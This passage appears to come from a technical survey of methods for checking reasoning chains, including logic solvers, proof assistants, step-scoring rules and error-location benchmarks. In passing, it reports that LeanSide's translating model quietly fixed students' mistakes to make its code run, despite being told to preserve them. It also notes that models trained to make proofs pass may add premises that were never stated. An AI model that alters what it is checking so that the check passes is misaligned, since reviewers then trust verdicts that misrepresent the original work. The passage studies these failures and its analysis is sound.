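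Two forward entailments in a row give a forward entailment, so the hypothesis follows. In the positive version, "The boy brought a toy to the park", both edits would remain reverse entailments, so the hypothesis would not follow.

Other combinations are less obvious. Going from "the pet is a cat" to "the pet is a dog" is an alternation, and going from there to "the pet is not a dog" is a negation. Together they give a forward entailment, because a cat is not a dog. But going from "dog" to "animal" and then to "cat" combines a forward with a reverse entailment, and we can't infer from these how "dog" relates to "cat".

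A reviewer can read such a proof without knowing any logic. Several steps of the frisbee chain by Ghosal and colleagues are edits of this kind. The method has trouble with steps that combine several premises, such as the one that makes Charlie quiet because he is big and young. It also can't derive "some birds don't fly" from "not all birds fly", because no series of local edits connects the two. Somebody still has to supply the labels, and the type of edit doesn't always determine the right one. Deleting an adjective usually makes a phrase broader, but deleting "fake" from "fake gun" doesn't, because a fake gun is not a gun.

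### Asking a solver for a counterexample

First-order logic can combine any number of premises, but every sentence has to become a formula. The program that checks the formulas is often a solver, which looks for a situation in which they are all true or proves that there is none. To test a step, the checker gives the solver the premises together with the denial of the conclusion. For the first step of Charlie's proof, the query looks like this in the input language of Z3, a widely used solver:

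```
(assert (Blue charlie))                                    premise F1
(assert (forall ((x Person)) (=> (Blue x) (Kind x))))      premise R1
(assert (not (Kind charlie)))                              conclusion, denied
(check-sat)
```

Z3 will return "unsat" (unsatisfiable) because Charlie can't be blue and unkind if all blue people are kind, so the conclusion follows. Without R1, it would return "sat" and could produce a counterexample in which Charlie is blue but not kind.

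A second query with the conclusion itself, not denied, separates a conclusion that lacks support from one that the premises rule out:

| Premises with the conclusion denied | Premises with the conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Possible | The conclusion follows |
| Possible | Impossible | The premises contradict the conclusion |
| Possible | Possible | The premises leave it open |
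| Impossible | Impossible | The premises contradict one another |

The last case is dangerous because anything follows from contradictory premises, so a checker that makes only the first query will pass every step. The solver may also run out of time, since no program can settle every question in first-order logic.

### What a pass or a failure can mean

When a step passes, the solver has verified only the formulas, which may not mean the same thing as the original sentence. A step can fail because it is wrong, because a premise was left unstated, or because the translation is bad, and the solver's output looks much the same in all three cases.

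*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes how a wrong step can pass. Students wrote proofs in linear algebra, a language model translated each step into the proof language Lean, and Lean checked the result. Some students left out a transpose, the operation that swaps the rows and columns of a matrix, and multiplied matrices whose dimensions don't fit. Lean rejects any statement containing such a product, so the model added the missing transpose to make the code run. Lean then proved the corrected statement.

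*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a failure caused by a bad step. In a ProofWriter puzzle, a mouse eats a tiger, and if anything eats the tiger, the tiger visits the mouse. The model solving the puzzle correctly inferred that the tiger visits the mouse, but it added in the same step that nothing else eats anything. The step failed because the puzzle didn't support this claim. The proof didn't need the claim, and a reworded version passed.

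*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an unstated premise. A caption describes a man and a woman on a park bench, the hypothesis is "People outside", and the explanation is that a man and a woman are at the park. Most readers would accept this explanation, but the prover could not derive the hypothesis because the formulas did not state that men and women are people or that parks are outside.

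The step about volcanoes can fail because of its translation. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*, show formulas for "Eruptions produce ash clouds" and "Ash blocks sunlight" in which one uses the name "ashCloud" and the other "ash". The formulas also differ on whether "block" describes one thing or relates two. Each formula is reasonable by itself, but a prover treats the mismatched terms as unrelated, so the proof can work only if both mismatches are fixed. Using one name for ash and ash clouds also adds the unstated assumption that an ash cloud blocks whatever ash blocks, which a strict reviewer might question.

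### VeriCoT: finding premises for each step

Many steps in a chain of thought rely on something unstated, so a solver that sees only the stated sentences will reject most of them. VeriCoT looks for the missing premises. For each step, it does the following:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, reusing names from earlier steps where possible. If it needs a new name, such as one for a person's age, it declares it and tries again.
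2. Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts what is already established, or follows from it.
3. If neither is the case, the model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense, and translates them. The program drops any that contradict the established formulas.
4. Z3 tests whether the step now follows. If not, the system marks the step as ungrounded.

Reusing names is a partial remedy for the "ash" problem. A second model can also judge whether the added premises are acceptable.

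In the worked example, a different Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The question is whether he qualifies for benefits in 2023. The second step looks like this:

```
Step             Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
Formula          age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18
Established      birthYear(charlie) = 2005
Added premise    for all x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)
```

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step follows from the birth year and the added premise. Feng and colleagues write that the claim "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict this premise, but a person who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. The claim would be ungrounded, not contradictory, unless the system also added a lower limit, such as that a person's age is at least the difference in years minus one. The distinction matters because a reviewer will look for a conflict if told the step is a contradiction,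 but for a missing premise if told it is ungrounded.

The last step, that Charlie qualifies in 2023, becomes "Qualifies(charlie)", which omits the year. The same formula could stand for "Charlie qualifies in 2043", when he will be at least 37, and that step would also pass.

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter puzzles, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax-law cases (SARA). The last column of the table follows from their other figures:

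| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers, all chains | Correct answers, passed | Correct answers, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right. On the other two datasets, chains that failed had correct answers almost as often as chains that passed. The rejections may still be justified, since a right answer can come from bad steps, but a user who discarded every failed chain would lose most of the correct answers. Without the search for premises, only 0.6% to 3.3% of chains passed.

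Letting the model add premises during the search is risky because it can make almost any step valid. The check then depends on whether those premises are true. In the first step of the worked example, the added premise is identical to the step, which is harmless there because the question contains the same information. A language model judge accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises and found 87% to 96% of the others grounded in the text, but these scores have the weaknesses of model judges.

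When Feng and colleagues showed the model its errors and asked it to revise, pass rates rose by 8 to 15 points, but the share of correct answers changed by less than two points in either direction. Some of the gain came from removing unnecessary claims, as in the puzzle about the mouse. Removing them makes a proof easier to check even if the answer was already right.

### Rewriting an explanation until it passes

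A failed check can also guide repairs to the explanation itself. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for this called Explanation-Refiner. It uses the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs and can call automatic provers to fill in steps.

One caption describes a smiling woman playing the violin, and the hypothesis is that a woman is playing an instrument. The explanation, "A violin is an instrument", becomes an axiom, a formula that Isabelle takes as given. The system represents the playing as an event with an agent and an object:

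```
Axiom        for all x: Violin(x) → Instrument(x)
Premise      Woman(w), Violin(v), Playing(p), Agent(p, w), Object(p, v), …
To prove     there is a playing event whose agent is a woman and whose object is an instrument
```

Treating the event as a separate object makes it possible to add details such as where the woman is playing. Isabelle reports any syntax errors, and the model corrects them and then writes a proof. If the proof fails, the model receives the first failed step and the sentences it relies on, and rewrites the explanation. The system also drops sentences that the proof doesn't use. It runs for up to ten rounds.

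The 2025 system works in the same way but adds a grammatical analysis before translation, a check on words like "all" and "some", and more detailed feedback. It also tests for contradictory axioms by replacing the conclusion with "False". If Isabelle can prove that, the axioms contradict one another and the model has to revise them. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed, with 100 from each collection:

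| System and model | Collection | At first | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, GPT-4 | e-SNLI | 36 | 84 |
| 2024, GPT-4 | QASC | 12 | 55 |
| 2024, GPT-4 | WorldTree | 2 | 37 |
| 2025, DeepSeek-V3 | e-SNLI | 41 | 95 |
| 2025, DeepSeek-V3 | QASC | 17 | 90 |
| 2025, DeepSeek-V3 | WorldTree | 7 | 73 |

The first-round figures understate how many of the explanations are valid. Valentino and colleagues translated explanations from the same collections by hand and found 39% of those from WorldTree valid, compared with 2% or 7% in the first round. The samples may differ, but failures in translation and proof search probably account for much of the gap. In the 2024 experiments, the final pass rate of Llama 2, a weaker model, rose from 7% to 65% on e-SNLI when GPT-4 took over only the translation.

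The final figures are for rewritten explanations, so they don't show that the originals were nearly right. Rewriting can also make a sentence false. To make a proof pass, one model wrote that all tetrapods have four limbs, although snakes are tetrapods. Such errors were rare. In the 2024 study, people found a factual error in under 3% of the QASC explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had repaired, and in none from the other two collections.

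### VeryTrace: running only what can run

Forcing every sentence into logic produces many bad translations. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, let a program check the parts that can run as code and leave the rest to a model. A language model first turns the reasoning into steps of four types:

| Type | Content | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | An assignment such as x = 2 × 15 | A program recalculates it |
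| Assume | A premise taken from the problem | A model compares it with the problem |
| Deduce | An inference with its premises and a named pattern, such as "if A then B; A; so B" | A model judges whether the claim follows |
| Conclude | The final answer | A model judges whether it follows from the earlier claims |

A program also rejects steps that cite later ones and tests the conditions it can evaluate, such as that a robot never enters a forbidden square. Another model extracts the facts and conditions from the problem without seeing the reasoning, because if it saw the reasoning, it might leave out a condition that the reasoning violates.

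The share of checking that is mechanical varies by subject. A program handled 81% of the checks on calculations in competition mathematics but 3% in stories about family relations, where VeryTrace relied mostly on a model's answers to well-organized questions. Replacing all the mechanical checks with model judgments lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 90% to 83%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. For robot plans in the largest of three test worlds, accuracy fell from 82% to 77%.

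Zhong and colleagues also tested the checker alone on solutions to school mathematics problems. It accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. Recalculating can't catch every error, because a calculation may be right and still use the wrong quantities. If a problem asks for the price of three tickets and the solution multiplies by two, the program will confirm the multiplication.

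### Proof assistants

Isabelle and Lean accept a proof only if every inference in it follows from rules and definitions already in the system. This is the strictest check available and the hardest for a translator to satisfy. When Chen and colleagues had their small model write complete Lean proofs instead of step records, only 13.8% of its attempts on hard logic problems had both the right answer and a proof that passed. On a set of still harder problems, the figure was 4.4%.

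*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty by translating one sentence at a time. Isabelle checks each sentence before the system moves on, and only a sentence that fails needs another attempt. A user who is sure that a failed step is correct can put it on hold and continue as if it had passed.

They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with correct worked solutions. With one attempt per step, 6.1% of the solutions passed completely, compared with 5.3% when the model translated the whole solution at once. With up to ten retries for each failed step, 27.9% passed completely, while in 50.5% no step passed. Since the solutions were correct, nearly all these failures must have come from errors in translation or from Isabelle failing to find a proof. The system also used only Isabelle's basic library.

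The test doesn't measure how often a wrong step would pass. This rate matters especially when the system may attempt up to ten translations, because each one is another chance to turn a false sentence into a provable formula.

Editing a proof so that each sentence can stand as a separate step helps but doesn't solve the translation problem. When Hu and colleagues lightly edited 100 number-theory proofs in this way, the number that passed completely rose from 6 to 12, but the share with no passing step hardly changed, from 35% to 32%.

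### LeanSide: comparing verdicts with experts

LeanSide does provide figures for wrong steps. Guo and colleagues used it in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course, where students wrote and revised proofs in two-hour sessions. The system splits a student's text into single claims and writes each one as a Lean statement with the proof left blank. A second component then tries to fill in the proof, using a library of small results prepared for the course. Keeping these tasks separate makes it harder for the system to replace the student's argument with its own.

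The 23 usable sessions produced 137 proofs. Experts judged 1,038 steps correct, 117 wrong and 4 too ambiguous to judge. They also compared each translation with what the student had written, and assessed the system's verdict only where the translation was faithful:

| Experts' judgment | Steps | Unfaithful translation | Faithful translation, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 | 40 |
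| Wrong | 117 | 22 | 1 |

When the translation was faithful, the verdict matched the experts' in 1,074 of 1,115 cases, or 96%. But the translation was unfaithful for 19% of the wrong steps and only 2% of the correct ones, so the system was least reliable on the steps it was supposed to catch. If every mistranslated wrong step passed, the system accepted 23 of the 117 wrong steps, or about 20%. The true number may be lower, since Guo and colleagues don't report a verdict for each of these steps.

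In twelve of the unfaithful translations, the model corrected a mistake, as it did with the missing transpose. The model was instructed to preserve mistakes, but it also had to produce a statement that Lean would accept, and some mistakes can't be expressed in Lean. In other cases, the model turned a student's vague sentence into a stronger claim.

The 40 correct steps failed for two main reasons. Some used an unusual strategy or a fact missing from the course library, so the system found no proof. In others, the student hadn't declared what kind of object a letter stood for. For example, if a student wrote P = UΣV without giving the dimensions, the system might treat the letters as ordinary numbers, although any classmate would know they were matrices. Only one wrong step passed despite a faithful translation. The system mistook it for a repetition of a known fact and never sent it to Lean.

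The experts followed the course's marking rubric, under which a mathematically valid step could count as wrong, so a different marker might get somewhat different figures. The system's errors on single steps also add up over a proof. It reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs and called another 4 incomplete.

A step may also pass for the wrong reason. One student read the comments in the Lean code and found that a step had passed because both sides of the equation were zero. Another step had passed because the system used the proof's final conclusion to prove it, which breaks the order condition.

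Failures were often hard to understand. Only 61 of 97 error messages about single steps identified the mistake as a human helper would. The error Lean reported usually concerned something several levels more detailed than the student's sentence.

LeanSide's best protection against bad translations is to translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and show it next to the original. The component that translates it back receives only the Lean code, so it can't copy the student's wording. Students noticed 83% of the unfaithful translations, and in 11 rounds of revision they found their own mistake because the back-translation differed from what they had written. The unfaithful translations they missed were usually next to a green mark, because students looked first at the steps with errors.

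### Testing the translation

Quan and colleagues had people look for errors in random samples of Isabelle code for the 2025 study. The ranges cover the three collections of explanations:

| Model | Wrong variables | Wrong implications | Wrong quantifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9–33% | 3–9% | 6–18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27–44% | 3–23% | 10–31% |

A quantifier is a word such as "all" or "some", and a typical error is to turn a statement about some animals into one about all of them. Isabelle can detect many errors with variables, but it cannot detect a reversed implication or an "all" that should have been "some".

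These errors don't show up in pass rates either, and an overly broad axiom can help a proof succeed. When the researchers removed the check on quantifiers, quantifier errors rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V3's final pass rates changed only from 95%, 90% and 73% to 96%, 93% and 70%.

Scoring a translation automatically is difficult. Quan and colleagues used a program to turn formulas back into sentences, then measured how similar the embeddings of these sentences were to those of the originals. This comparison can reveal invented content, but "all animals are mammals" and "some animals are mammals" would probably score as very similar. Zhong and colleagues had a model rate translations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.72 when VeryTrace's verdict was right and 7.55 when it was wrong, a gap too small to identify the bad translations.

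Lee and colleagues test whether translating sentences into logic preserves entailment. They take steps that people have already accepted, translate every sentence, and count how often a prover can still derive the conclusion. To exclude accidental successes, they require that the proof use every premise and that the conclusion introduce no new names. On steps from EntailmentBank, GPT-4o's translations preserved 2.9% of the entailments, and those of a small T5 model they trained for the task preserved 7.4%. When they allowed 16 translations per sentence and counted a step if any combination worked, the figures rose to 13.2% for GPT-4o and 32.8% for the T5 model.

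Inconsistent names explain part of this. Before the special training, the T5 model also used the same name with different numbers of arguments. For example, "CausesCycles" had two arguments in ten formulas and three arguments in four others, and a prover can't match the two versions. The models translated each sentence separately, without access to the names used in the other sentences. A system that reuses the vocabulary from earlier steps, as VeriCoT does, should do better.

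But the target should be below 100%, because EntailmentBank follows the everyday standard, which lets a step leave premises unstated. A faithful translation of such a step should fail. A model trained to make proofs succeed may learn to add the missing premise to a formula, which raises the score but makes the translation less faithful. The test would be more informative if it also included steps that don't follow and counted how many pass.

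A reviewer can check a single step in a similar way. If the step fails, the reviewer can first compare the names in the formulas, since a mismatch like "ash" and "ashCloud" is easy to spot and fix, and then look at the solver's counterexample. A counterexample in which the park is indoors points to an unstated premise, while one that fits everything in the text suggests that the step itself is bad. If the step passes, the reviewer can read the formula back in English without looking at the original, then translate a deliberately broken version of the step, with "some" changed to "all" or a "not" removed. If the broken version also passes, either the step didn't depend on the changed word or the translation lost it.

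## Judging the whole chain

A proof can fail even when a reviewer has approved each of its steps, because the steps may not connect or may not reach the hypothesis. If the reviewer scores each step instead of answering yes or no, somebody also has to decide how to combine the scores into a judgment of the whole proof.

### Checks that ignore the meaning

If each line lists what it came from, a program can test these connections. This is a faulty proof that Charlie is quiet:

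```
F1   Charlie is blue.
F2   Charlie is big.
R1   Blue people are kind.
R2   Kind people are young.
R3   Big young people are quiet.
```

S1   Charlie is kind.              from F1, R1
S2   Charlie is young.             from S3, R2
S3   Charlie is kind and young.    from S1, S2
S4   Charlie is blue and big.      from F1, F2
S5   Charlie is big and quiet.     from F2, S2, R5
```

Every line from S1 to S5 really does follow from the premises, so someone who skims the sentences will find nothing wrong. The structural checks find five faults:

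| Check | Fault |
|---|---|
| Every cited line exists | S5 cites R5, which is not there |
| Every cited line comes earlier | S2 cites S3 |
| No line depends on itself | S2 depends on S3, and S3 on S2 |
| The last line depends on every conclusion | Nothing uses S4 |
| The last line is the hypothesis | S5 adds that Charlie is big |

In a numbered list, checking that each line cites only earlier lines also catches circles. Circles are still worth reporting separately, because moving a line is enough to fix a citation to a later line, but a circle needs a new inference. A proof stored as a graph has no line numbers, so only the check for circles applies.

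The program starts at the last line and follows the citations back, marking each line it reaches. Any conclusion left unmarked is unused. Counting citations would miss some unused conclusions, because the line that cites a conclusion may itself be unused. Unused premises are not a flaw in the proof, since they may be distractors.

Repairing one fault can create another. Once S2 cites S1 instead of S3, the circle is gone but S3 is unused, so we have to run the checks again. Deleting S3 and S4, correcting R5 to R3 and removing "big" from the last line restores the original three-step proof.

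A program that compares the last line word for word with the hypothesis will reject "Charlie is a quiet person". EntailmentWriter avoided this problem by ending its proofs with the label "hypot" instead of a sentence. But nothing prevented unused conclusions, which Dalvi and colleagues found in two of the 50 imperfect trees they examined.

These checks take almost no effort, but they don't test validity. If S2 read "Charlie is young, from S1 and F2", it would pass them all, even though being kind and big doesn't imply being young.

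### Combining the scores of steps

Suppose a verifier gives the three steps of the repaired proof scores of .90, .80 and .95. NLProofS, the search system of Yang and colleagues, would combine them like this:

```
score of a given premise  =  1
score of a conclusion     =  the lowest of its step's score and its premises' scores
score of the proof        =  the score of the hypothesis
```

The obvious alternative is to multiply. *Entailer* does this, while TREEWISE's tree score uses the weakest step. Yang and colleagues describe the minimum as just one simple option and did not compare it with others. The table shows the score of each conclusion under both rules:

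| Conclusion | Step's score | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie is kind | .90 | .90 | .90 |
| Charlie is young | .80 | .80 | .72 |
| Charlie is quiet | .95 | .80 | .684 |

If the scores are probabilities and the errors are independent, the product is the chance that all three steps are valid. If each step has a 3% chance of error, the chance that a proof has no errors is .97¹⁰, or about 74%, for ten steps and about 54% for twenty. The minimum score is .97 for a proof of any length.

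Errors are often not independent, for example when a verifier misunderstands a word that occurs in several steps. However the errors are related, the chance that all three steps are valid is at most .80, the chance for the weakest step alone, and at least 1 − (.10 + .20 + .05) = .65, the chance if the errors never coincide. The minimum is therefore the highest chance the scores allow, and it is exact only if the middle step is wrong whenever either of the others is.

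The minimum step score is misleading when a proof has many doubtful steps. A proof with ten steps at .80 gets the same score as a proof with one step at .80 and nine certain ones, although the product for the ten doubtful steps is only .11. A search that maximizes the minimum also doesn't reward improvements to any step but the weakest.

Multiplying step scores misleads when proofs divide the argument into different numbers of steps. A single leap scored .92 scores higher than two careful steps at .95 each, whose product is about .90. Multiplying is also sensitive to scores that are not real probabilities. If a verifier never scores a step above .90, ten flawless steps get at most about .35. When two branches use the same intermediate conclusion, multiplying the branches' scores counts the step that produced it twice. Multiplying each step's score only once over the whole proof fixes this,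 and taking the minimum step score avoids it.

An average is worse than either, because good steps can offset a fatal one in the score. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians marked every step of model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

The minimum step score is a reasonable choice for ranking several proofs of similar length. To estimate how likely a proof is to be right, I would want the product of the step scores, from a verifier calibrated against human verdicts so that about nine in ten steps with a score of .90 are valid.

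### Comparing a proof with a reference

Most experiments score a proof by its resemblance to a stored one. EntailmentBank's scoring program first pairs each intermediate conclusion in the generated tree with the reference conclusion that rests on the most similar set of leaves. It then calculates four measures:

- Leaves: does the tree use the same given facts as the reference?
- Steps: does each step have exactly the same inputs as a step in the reference?
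- Intermediates: is each intermediate conclusion close enough in meaning to its partner? BLEURT, a model trained to rate how similar two sentences are, has to give the pair more than 0.28.
- Overall: are the leaves, steps and intermediates all perfect? The tree scores 1 if so and 0 otherwise.

Each of the first three is reported both as an F1 score, which gives partial credit, and as the share of trees with no error of that kind.

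Charlie's last step shows how a valid proof can fail. Suppose the reference derives the hypothesis from three premises at once, and the generator splits this into two steps:

```
Reference    Charlie is big + Charlie is young + R3  →  Charlie is quiet

Generated    Charlie is big + Charlie is young       →  Charlie is big and young
             Charlie is big and young + R3           →  Charlie is quiet
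```

Both versions are valid, and the generated one is arguably easier to check. The leaves match perfectly, but neither generated step has the same three inputs as the reference step, so the step score and the overall score are both 0.

Dalvi and colleagues had people rate a random sample of 50 trees that EntailmentWriter had built from only the needed facts. The raters judged 58% of them entirely correct, while exact matching over the 340 test questions gave about 35%. With only 50 trees rated, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 44% and 72%, so it is uncertain how far exact matching undercounts correct trees. Counting as correct the quarter of non-matching trees that were valid would raise the 35% to roughly 51%.

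The undercount probably grows with the length of the proof, because there are more ways to arrange the same facts. Three premises can combine two at a time in 3 different trees, four premises in 15 and five in 105, though many of these arrangements would need very odd intermediate sentences. These are EntailmentWriter's results when it also received distractors:

| Steps in the reference | All leaves right | Whole tree right |
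|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.4% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 58.3% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 32.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 31.6% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 32.1% | 0% |
| 6 or more | 5.9% | 0% |

Regrouping doesn't affect the leaves, so the fall in the middle column shows that longer proofs really were harder. The right-hand column exaggerates the difficulty. A third of the three-step proofs had exactly the right facts, but none counted as correct. Yang and colleagues therefore used the leaves to study the effect of length.

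Matching can also be too generous. On 300 hand-scored pairs of sentences, the BLEURT test accepted 88% of the good intermediate conclusions and 20% of the bad ones. Storing every possible proof avoids both problems for the rule puzzles, but it isn't possible for a question about mosquitoes.

### Scoring without a reference

A user who asks a new question has no reference proof. ROSCOE (Golovneva and others) and ReCEval (Prasad and others) were early attempts, around 2023, to score a chain without one. According to *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025), such methods generally give one score for the whole chain, so a reviewer can't tell from the score where to look.

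Their tests of correctness also compare sentences in pairs, which doesn't work for a step with several premises. Neither "Charlie is big" nor "Charlie is young" entails or contradicts "Charlie is quiet". A test that looks for contradictions will therefore accept the conclusion whether or not R3 is present, and a test that requires entailment will reject it either way.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested two measures from each system on artificial proofs with a missing rule. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the measures had F1 scores between .34 and .51, while simply showing the model the whole chain gave .63. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) still uses ROSCOE, however, to rate the faithfulness, informativeness and grammar of reasoning.

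### Finding the first error

Later benchmarks ask the judge to point to a line. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. The judge has to name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. One solution looks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°:

```
1   Cosine repeats every 360°.
2   So cos 568° = cos 208°.
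3   cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4   cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
```

The first error is in line 3, where the formula lacks a minus sign. Continuing from line 4 gives n = 28 instead of the correct 152.

ProcessBench doesn't label the steps after the first error, because a later step can follow correctly from a wrong premise and people disagree about how to label such a step. Even the first error was hard to find, though the annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see a reference solution. Up to five annotators checked each solution, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed.

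The score combines two shares. Let a be the share of faulty solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and c the share of correct solutions that it passes:

```
score = 2 × a × c / (a + c)
```

A judge that approves everything gets c = 1 and a = 0, so its score is 0. The benchmark calls this score F1, but it isn't the usual F1, which combines misses and false alarms.

High scores in mathematics have not carried over to logic. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, built a similar test from other subjects, with FOLIO's problems as the deductive part:

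| Judge | ProcessBench | Deductive problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.5 with extended thinking | 80.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with extended thinking | 84.4 | 50.1 |

The deductive solutions average 21 steps, while those in ProcessBench average about 7, so length may explain part of the gap. Annotator disagreement explains little of it. One of the three annotators still dissented after discussion on 24% of the deductive solutions, so a typical annotator matched the final label about 92% of the time. Newer models may do better.

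The two judges also make different errors. Across all the faulty solutions in LSR-Ben, GPT-5.5 without extended thinking flagged a step before the labelled error in 42% of cases and missed the error in 18%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, both figures were 24%. Flagging an earlier step isn't always a mistake, because a strict judge may flag a gap that the annotators accepted.

Judges are better at detecting that a proof is wrong than at locating the error. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 scored 89.5 for its verdicts on whole solutions and 69.7 for locating the first error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5 and 52.5. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports the same pattern for long computer tasks. In its software engineering runs, none of six leading models found the exact first mistake more than 27% of the time. If a judge flags line 6, a reviewer should take the warning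 seriously but also check the lines that line 6 depends on.

A missing step is harder still to catch, since there is no line to point to. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), how often a model detected an omission depended heavily on the prompt. It caught 31% of omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error, and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean chains in both cases. With a prompt aimed at omissions, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the clean chains. Contradictions were easy to catch with any of the prompts.

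### Telling an error from its consequences

ProcessBench ignores the steps after an error, while Hard2Verify marks every step derived from a mistake as wrong. Neither benchmark identifies what the writer needs to repair. In the cosine example, line 4 comes after the error but doesn't depend on it, because cos(−28°) equals cos 28°. The conclusion n = 28 is wrong only because it depends on line 3.

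Mukherjee and colleagues separate these cases by linking each step to its premises:

1. A language model lists the earlier lines that a step needs, and no others.
2. The model checks the calculation in the step by itself, then checks the logic with only those lines in view.
3. A program follows the links. If a step is fine but one of its premises is wrong, the step has what they call an accumulation error.

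The result is two separate verdicts, one on the inference and one on what it rests on:

| Does it follow from the lines it cites? | Are those lines sound? | Status | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sound | None |
| Yes | No | Inherited error | Correct the earlier line, then derive this one again |
| No | Yes or no | Its own error | Correct this step |

The judge assumes the cited lines are true when answering the first question. The second question needs no further judgment once the earlier lines have been judged.

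Finding the links was the easier part. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o found 94% of the needed premises, and 86% of the lines it listed were needed. Missing a premise does more harm than listing an extra one, because it makes a valid step look unsupported. Asking the model about each pair of lines separately took many more queries and was less precise, since the model also listed lines that mattered only indirectly.

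The table shows how often two models classified steps correctly in school mathematics solutions with wrong answers:

| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Own errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, everything so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, only the premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, everything so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, only the premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

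The biggest gain is in inherited errors, and some of it must come from having a program trace them instead of relying on the model to detect them. But false alarms also increased, and Llama's accuracy on entirely correct solutions to competition problems fell from 96% to 78%. The labels came from another model, o1-preview, and when two of the researchers checked 71 samples, they found problems with the error labels in 5.

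*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) combines such links with outside checks. Its method looks up factual claims, tests the logic with Z3, and uses the tree of premises to show how an error spreads.

### When the verdicts are uncertain

A program can follow the links only if each earlier line is judged either sound or unsound. ARES, a method by You and colleagues, also works with probabilities. It goes through the chain from the top, showing the judge only the earlier lines it has kept. If the judge gives a line a probability of 0.80, ARES keeps that line in 80% of its runs. The line's final score is its average score over all runs.

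When each step in a chain is worthless without the one before, ARES gives the same result as multiplying the scores, so .90, .80 and .95 again lead to .684. But ARES counts a conclusion only once even if several later steps use it, because each run either keeps it or drops it for all of them. A conclusion with a second, independent source of support also keeps most of its score when the first source fails.

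In one artificial proof, the rules say which symbol leads to which, and no rule leads from AZ to SG:

| Line | ARES | Judge that sees all earlier lines | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| VD gives H3 | .79 | 1.00 | Sound |
| H3 gives AZ | .82 | 1.00 | Sound |
| AZ gives SG | .00 | .00 | Unsound, no such rule |
| SG gives C6 | .00 | 1.00 | Unsound, SG is not established |

The ordinary judge rejects SG but accepts it as a premise one line later, whereas ARES has already dropped it by then. On artificial chains of up to 50 steps, ARES kept an F1 score of at least .89, while the other methods fell to between .30 and .40.

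On more natural reasoning, ARES lost nearly all of its advantage. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it scored .640 on one collection, compared with .643 for a judge that read the whole chain. On another, it scored .708, compared with .699 for a judge that saw all earlier lines. You et al. explain that these collections contain few inherited errors and don't always label them. ARES also can't compensate for a judge that is bad at single steps, as its results with a smaller model showed.

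### Errors that show up late

All these methods assume that a judge will object to a bad step when it reaches that step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that a wrong step can look plausible until a later one exposes it. Their method, PRO, therefore judges each step and also tests whether it is a good basis for the next. Where the two results disagree, PRO splits the passage into smaller steps and tests again. It then lists the steps that may be wrong, rewrites each one and checks whether the problem goes away.

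On ProcessBench's school problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, PRO located 76.8% of the first errors, compared with 71.0% for a method that only checks forwards and 68.6% for premise links. But PRO passed only 90.7% of the correct solutions, while the forward method passed 97.4%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods tied at 68.1%. Premise links did better than reading the whole solution for two of the four models tested and worse for the other two.

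PRO had a clearer advantage on long sums with known dependencies. It scored 56.5% on the largest sums, compared with 46.6% for the forward method, but was slightly behind on the smallest.

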